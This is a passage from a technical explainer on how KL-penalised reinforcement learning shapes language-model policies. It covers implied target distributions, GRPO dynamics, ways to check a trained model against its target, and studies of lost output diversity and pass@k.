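Real runs can end far from these fixed points. Mroueh trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics with TRL's version of GRPO at β = 0.1, and measured pass rates from 50 samples per question. For any question the original model solved at least once in 50 attempts, his formula predicts a pass rate of almost 100%. The average pass rate over all test questions rose only from 21% to 37.5% in one pass through the training data. Among the questions he tracked, some reached a pass rate of 100%, some had pass rates that oscillated, and those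 the model had never solved hardly changed. The gap between measured and predicted pass rates shrank during training and then levelled off.

### Training without a penalty

At β = 0, any mix of perfect answers is optimal, so the path of training has to determine the mix. Consider an idealised update in which each response's probability grows in proportion to how far its reward lies above the current average:

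dπ(y)/dt = π(y) · (r(y) − mean reward).

Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it for natural selection, as Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain. Dividing by π(y) gives the growth rate of log π(y). For two responses, the mean reward cancels:

d/dt log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) = r(y₁) − r(y₂).

After time t, the log odds have therefore changed by t times the reward difference. If training starts at the reference model, the policy at time t is

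π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(t · r(y)).

This is the implied target with t in place of 1/β. Stopping the three-response example at t = 2 gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, the same as optimising fully at β = 0.5. This helps explain why Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on gold scores as early stopping.

Training with a penalty also follows this family of distributions under the idealised dynamics. The penalty slows the growth of the tilt λ, so that dλ/dt = 1 − βλ and

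λ(t) = (1 − exp(−βt)) / β.

λ is close to t early on and approaches 1/β only much later. With β = 0.001 and t = 10, λ is 9.95, while the implied target has a tilt of 1,000. The result of a run with a very small β may therefore depend almost entirely on when the run stopped.

Errors in the checker slow the shift towards correct answers. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The average reward gap is then 0.7, so the tilt between correct and wrong answers after time t is 0.7t instead of t. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python with artificial errors in the rewards. Accuracy rose when the checker accepted correct programs more often than wrong ones, and fell when it accepted wrong programs more often.

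Ordinary gradient ascent on a table of scores departs from the ideal path even with a perfect checker, because it favours responses that are already common, as described earlier. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* gives the resulting rule:

d/dt log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) = π(y₁) · a(y₁) − π(y₂) · a(y₂),

where a is a response's reward minus the average reward. The paper's abstract has the log odds growing with the reward difference alone, which is true of the idealised update but not of this one.

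At the start of the three-response example, B has a probability of 0.25 and an advantage of 0.325, so its term is 0.081. C has a probability of 0.05 and an advantage of 0.825, so its term is 0.041. C's probability therefore falls relative to B's at first, although C's reward is twice as high. When the average reward reaches 0.41, the policy gives about 28% A, 62% B and 10% C. Its KL from the reference model is about 0.37 nats, whereas the implied target with the same average reward has a KL of 0.25 nats. No value of β gives the policy's mixture as the implied target.

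The same effect disadvantages rare correct answers, which the ideal path would keep in their reference proportions. In the GRPO dynamics that Rad and colleagues analyse, the correct answer that starts out most common eventually takes over, unless there is an exact tie. Lambert reports a finding by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that, among policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find ones close to the original model in KL. This seems to support the ideal path. The two results are compatible if real runs stop long before one answer takes over, or if shared parameters make the probabilities of related answers rise and fall together.

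Stopping time is also a poor measure of the tilt late in training. With a perfect checker, Rad and colleagues find that the failure rate under GRPO eventually falls as 4/(ηt)², where η is the learning rate. The log odds of passing then grow as 2 · log(ηt/2), so training for twice as long adds only about 1.4 to the tilt, whereas on the ideal path it would double the tilt. Large networks differ further from the ideal path because an update on one prompt changes the model's answers to others, and the sampled groups may miss rare answers.

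The ideal formula is still useful as a comparison. If we know how much a trained policy's average reward changed, we can find the λ for which the formula gives the same change, then check whether the formula with that λ also predicts the odds between individual responses.

### Resetting the reference model

Some runs replace the reference model with the current policy from time to time. If each of k rounds at β reaches its optimum, the final policy is the target for β/k, because every round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. If the rounds use different coefficients, their tilts (1/β) add, so rounds at 0.5 and 0.1 together have a tilt of 2 + 10 = 12.

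Resetting the reference model can make drift look smaller than it is. After two rounds at β = 0.5 in the three-response example, the policy is 0.28 nats from its current reference model but 1.11 nats from the original one. Tracking total drift requires keeping the original model and measuring the KL from it as well.

The β/k rule depends on the reverse penalty and on each round reaching its optimum. With a forward penalty, two rounds at β = 0.5 give 0.13, 0.14 and 0.73, while a single round at β = 0.25 gives 0.17, 0.12 and 0.71. If rounds stop early under the idealised dynamics, each adds only (1 − exp(−βT))/β to the tilt, where T is the round's length. This is close to T when β is small, so resetting the reference then changes little compared with training for longer.

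### What published recipes use

The published coefficients range from zero to about 0.1, but the form of the penalty varies too:

| Recipe or software | Coefficient | Form |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO in TRL, default in early 2025 | 0.04 | K3 in the loss |
| open-instruct | 0.05 | In the loss |
| Mroueh's GRPO experiment | 0.1 | TRL's GRPO |
| Shah and colleagues, with older samples | 0.005 | Four forms compared |
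| An open-instruct run on OLMo-2-7B | 0 | None |
| GLM-5, Kimi K2 to K3, TMax | 0 | None |

Lambert is the source for open-instruct and the last two rows. The GLM-5 team removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement, and the Kimi recipes don't use a reference model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* still includes a KL penalty in its objective, using the corrected K3 estimator.

In the OLMo run, the reward climbed over about a million sampled responses while the KL from the reference model rose and then fluctuated. Lambert considers this a healthy pattern. Because β was zero, the KL was measured but did not affect training.

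Shah and colleagues say only that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty when the samples are old. They credit this to Bartoldson and colleagues and don't give a schedule for the resets.

Some libraries let users select the reverse-KL target. Shah and colleagues list settings for veRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL that put K1 in the reward. With GRPO, users also have to turn off division by the standard deviation, or the effective β will still vary between prompts.

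Lambert reports that recipes for tool-using agents now mainly control a different kind of drift, between the probabilities assigned to tokens when samples are generated and those assigned during training. These can diverge over a long task because the policy being trained moves away from the version that produced the samples, and because the generation and training software can assign slightly different probabilities. In TMax, instability increased beyond 10 turns and was absent below five. Several recipes therefore ignore tokens for which the two probabilities differ too much. This limits the error in each update but not the total distance from the original model, so how far the policy moves still depends on the length of training.

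## Checking a trained model against its target

A run can stop early, follow a biased gradient or lose good responses along the way, so the target is only a prediction until someone compares it with the trained model. The target formula supplies a test. Taking its logarithm and subtracting the reward term from both sides gives

log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β = −log Z(x).

The right-hand side is the same for every response to a prompt. So we can take several responses, compute

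d(y) = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β

with the trained policy π, and see whether d varies. In the three-response example at β = 0.25, suppose training has produced a collapsed policy that answers C 95% of the time:

| Response | Target | Collapsed policy | log(π/π_ref) | r/β | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.13 | 0.02 | −3.56 | 0 | −3.56 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.03 | −2.12 | 2 | −4.12 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 4 | −1.06 |

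If the policy matched the target, d would be −1.66 in every row. A row's difference from −1.66 is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the target's. For C the difference is +0.61, so the policy produces C 1.8 times as often as the target would. For B it is −2.46, so the policy produces B about a twelfth as often as the target would.

The average of d over the policy's own responses is −1.20. Adding log Z, which is 1.66, gives 0.47 nats. This is the reverse KL from the policy to its target, or the KL that training has left to remove. Most of it is already in the training logs, because the remaining KL equals

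log Z + KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (average reward)/β,

which here is 1.66 + 2.66 − 3.86. Only log Z needs a separate estimate.

Comparing values of d with each other doesn't need log Z. It doesn't strictly need β either, because at the target the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) is linear in the reward, with slope 1/β. In the table, the step from A to B implies a β of 0.35 and the step from B to C implies 0.10, so this policy isn't the target for these rewards at any β. A run with K3 in the loss should fail this test even if it converges, because its target has a different form. At that target, π_ref/π for a single-choice response should decrease linearly with the reward.

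The probabilities must be for whole responses, computed without the lowered temperature or the cut-off for unlikely tokens that people often use when generating text. Two papers turn the same condition into a training loss. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) minimises the squared error in the equation above, and *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (2023), which is not about language models, minimises the variance of the estimates of log Z. After training with such a loss, a fair check needs fresh responses.

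### Estimating log Z

As in forecasting, the average of exp(r/β) over reference samples estimates Z. That average is correct in expectation, but its logarithm tends to be too low, because an underestimate of Z lowers the logarithm more than an equal overestimate raises it. When β is small, most samples also miss the rare responses that contribute much of Z.

If we draw ten reference samples in the example, there is a 60% chance that none of them is C. In that case, the average weight is about 2.7 instead of 5.3, the estimate of log Z is about 0.99, and the remaining KL comes out at −0.21 nats. A KL divergence can't be negative, so the error is obvious here. A smaller underestimate of log Z is harder to notice, and it makes the model look closer to its target than it is.

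The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a method that estimates β log Z as the average reward of a group of samples. This estimate is also too low unless all the rewards are equal. In the example, it would average 0.175, while the true value is 0.416.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, bound log Z from above and below. In the simplest version, we draw K responses from any model whose probabilities we can compute, and weight each by π_ref(y) · exp(r/β) divided by that model's probability. The expected log of the average weight is a lower bound on log Z. If one of the K responses is instead an exact sample from the target, the expected log is an upper bound.

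With K = 1 and the collapsed policy as the sampling model, the lower and upper bounds on log Z are 1.20 and 2.46. They differ by 1.26, the sum of the two KL divergences between policy and target, 0.47 in reverse and 0.80 forward. A larger K brings both bounds closer to log Z. Filtering the reference model's outputs can produce exact target samples, but on one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks this could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. They reduce the computation needed by learning which unfinished responses are promising and devoting more samples to those.

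### What the samples can miss

A policy that has lost half of its target's probability mass but kept the rest in proportion is only 0.69 nats from the target in reverse KL, as calculated earlier. On the policy's own samples, d is constant at 0.69 above −log Z, so we can detect the loss with a good estimate of log Z from the reference model. If we estimate Z from the policy's samples instead, the estimate covers only the half the policy kept, and the remaining KL appears to be zero.

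The test therefore also needs responses from the reference model. A lost response has a very low d in this set. Neither set of samples helps if the target favours a response that both models almost never produce, such as one with an extreme reward.

### Distances measured on small models

Zhao and colleagues used their bounds to measure how far trained policies were from known targets. One set came from PPO, which minimises the reverse KL to the target, and another from a distributional policy gradient (DPG), which minimises the forward KL:

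| Task and model | PPO, reverse KL | PPO, forward KL | DPG, reverse KL | DPG, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories, TinyStories-33M | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| One-star reviews, GPT2-Medium | 1.04 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Filling in missing text, TinyStories-33M | 19.4 | 14.1 | 13.3 | 4.9 |

A policy that reproduced 38% of its target's probability mass and dropped the rest would have a reverse KL of 0.98 nats. In the third task, the model had to write 15 tokens that led into a given ending, and the figures are averages over 2,000 endings. PPO's reverse KL was more than one nat per token. DPG's was lower, even though PPO minimises reverse KL directly, so PPO probably hadn't found the best fit its network allowed. DPG had the advantage of exact samples from the target on this task.

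These are very small models with short outputs. It is unclear whether anyone has published a comparable measurement for an RLHF model with billions of parameters.

### Coarser measures

Most projects track simpler quantities, and each tests only part of the prediction.

**Pass rate.** For a yes-or-no check, the formula predicts the pass rate on each prompt. A miss also puts a floor under the remaining KL. If the target passes 90% of the time and the model 60%, the remaining KL is at least

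0.6 · log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.1) = 0.31 nats.

A pass rate that matches the forecast is weaker evidence that the model matches its target distribution, since a model that gives the same correct answer every time can also have that pass rate.

**Entropy.** The trained model's entropy should be compared with the target's, which can be higher or lower than the reference model's. In the example, entropy is 0.75 nats for the reference model, 0.98 for the target and 0.23 for the collapsed policy. A fall in entropy may be harmless if only wrong answers have disappeared.

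Token-level entropy is a poor measure of whether responses differ in substance. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to find paths through graphs, where different routes pass through different categories of objects. They found that token-level entropy did not capture how many categories appeared in 64 responses or how quickly extra samples solved new problems.

With a yes-or-no reward, the target's pass rate on every prompt is at least as high as the reference model's, so its pass@k can't be lower at any k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) therefore argues that the exact optimum can't explain a fall in pass@k. If pass@k on training prompts falls below the reference model's by more than sampling noise, the policy has missed its target, whatever β was. On new prompts, the fall may come from poor generalisation.

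This makes pass@k a useful test for people who know neither β nor the model's probabilities. But it doesn't show how many ways a model can solve each problem, because a model that has memorised one correct proof per problem has a perfect pass@k.

**KL in both directions.** At the target, the gain in average reward over the reference model equals β times the sum of the reverse and forward KL from that model. This can be checked without estimating log Z. The collapsed policy fails the check because its gain is 0.79, while β times the sum of its KLs (2.66 and 2.87 nats) is 1.38.

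In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked the forward and reverse KL in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. They first trained it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, until its validation accuracy peaked. They then continued training with that checkpoint as the reference model, at β = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. After 100 more steps, a larger β had reduced the reverse KL drastically and the forward KL much less, though they give the values only in a plot. Accuracy on a set of competition problems eventually fell when β was 0.1 or below, and was stable but stopped improving when β was 1.

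Huang, Wu and colleagues conclude that the policy had dropped valid solutions, a change that the reverse KL hardly penalises. The forward KL alone doesn't establish this. If a reference model passes half the time, the target at β = 0.1 is 0.69 nats from it in reverse KL and 4.3 nats in forward KL, although the correct answers keep the same proportions relative to one another. The forward KL is high only because wrong answers have become very unlikely. Comparing the two models' probabilities on only the correct reference responses would show whether the policy had dropped valid solutions.

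The main runs also used K3 in the loss. K3's gradient at each token is that of a forward KL, so the properties of the reverse KL can't be the whole explanation.

### From symptoms to remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted reference samples are nearly all one response | The target itself is concentrated | Raise β or change the rewards |
| d differs between equally rewarded responses | Poor fit | Start with a moderate tilt, use another divergence or draw more samples per prompt |
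| d is constant on policy samples but above −log Z | The policy has lost part of the target | Add correct reference responses to training |
| The log-ratio is a straight line in the reward, but with the wrong slope | The run stopped early, or GRPO's division by the standard deviation changed β | Train longer or turn off the division |
| Pass@1 rises while pass@k falls below the reference model's | Training has lost rare correct answers to hard prompts | Stop earlier, or hold the policy to the reference model on those prompts |
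| Measured reward rises while a trusted judge's scores fall | Errors in the reward | Correct the reward or raise β |
| The estimated remaining KL is negative | The estimate of log Z is too low | Draw more reference samples |
| The reference model's own outputs lack variety | An earlier training stage | Change that stage or its data |

The causes can overlap. A symptom on one prompt may be noise, so it is worth checking for it on many prompts before changing the training.

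### Lost variety in released models

Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF reduced variety both among responses to one input and across inputs. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, cite that work and ask at which stage the loss happens. They used Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. For 13 models with 7 billion parameters, they generated 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how far apart the responses were in meaning. The table shows changes as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

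| Model line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, trained directly from the base model | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of diversity in the first two lines happened before reinforcement learning began. The reference model for a penalised reinforcement learning stage is normally the model from the stage before, so the stage's target would inherit that loss. Comparing a finished model only with the base model can therefore make earlier losses look like effects of reinforcement learning. This pattern holds on average but not on every task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity in the Instruct line.

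Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% remained on a programming test. Varied wording can also hide a loss of variety in content. In the Think line's stories, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

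### Pass@k below the base model

Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained with verifiable rewards beat their base models at pass@1 but do worse at pass@k when k is large. They took this as evidence that training reweights existing abilities without adding new ones. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) cites a reply from Liu and colleagues, who argue that prolonged training does extend what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model.

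Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on olympiad-level mathematics and generated 256 answers per test problem. Over three runs, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, about as much as it varied between runs. But on problems that the base model solved roughly 0.2% to 10% of the time, pass@256 fell by 39 percentage points.

Zhou's explanation is that the model rarely produces correct answers to such problems during training. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight samples contains no correct answer 92% of the time, and GRPO gets no signal. Meanwhile, updates on other problems can make correct answers even rarer. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the paper reports about 654 lost problems in the rare group and only about 201 overall, without explaining the difference.

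Zhou also compared several remedies in single runs:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO, no penalty, 1,000 steps | 25.0% | 68.4% |
| The same, stopped at 300 steps | 25.0% | 70.2% |
| KL penalty on all problems, β = 0.035 | 23.8% | 70.3% |
| KL penalty instead of reward on hard problems | 28.8% | 73.2% |

In the last row, a problem counts as hard if none of eight base-model samples solves it. The advantage over plain GRPO held in all three runs of that comparison. Stopping early kept more coverage at the same accuracy, which suggests that the last 700 steps made the model worse overall.

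*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained for 20 passes through a mathematics dataset. Between the 5th and 20th passes, pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Yuan and colleagues argue that a falling average doesn't rule out new abilities, because gains on some problems can coincide with larger losses on others. Some problems that the base model failed 256 times became solvable after training. That count should be compared with how many of those problems the base model would solve in another 256 attempts. A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256, with no training in between. Their stronger evidence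 is that training only on problems with no success among eight samples raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

Accuracy itself can also collapse late in training. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, saw this in Qwen and Phi models under five training recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty. They propose an early warning based on the gradient of each response's log-probability with respect to the model's logits:

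index = (squared length of the summed gradients) / (sum of their squared lengths).

The index is about 1 when the responses' gradients are unrelated and equals the number of responses when the gradients are identical. In the paper's GRPO run, it passed an alarm level of 1.013 early in training, well before accuracy fell. Crossing that level is therefore a reason to run the slower checks, but it doesn't predict when a collapse will come.

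### When the training details are unpublished

Outsiders often have only samples from a model. They can measure the variety of its outputs and its pass rates, but they can't calculate what the target distribution predicts for either without the reward, the reference model and β. Narrow outputs could come from a concentrated target, a poor fit to the target or a reference model that was already narrow. Even the policy's exact probabilities wouldn't identify the cause on their own, since any policy that gives every response some probability is the implied target for some reward.

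Some tests are possible even when a developer discloses only part of the training setup. With the weights of the reference and trained models and a public checker, anyone can compare log-ratios among correct responses without knowing β. If the developer also publishes a graded reward model, they can estimate β from the slope of the log-ratio against the reward. The Olmo 3 checkpoints allow the first test wherever a public checker exists. Their reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty, so there is no β to recover, but the gap in log-ratio between correct and incorrect responses would still measure how strong a tilt the run had produced when it stopped.
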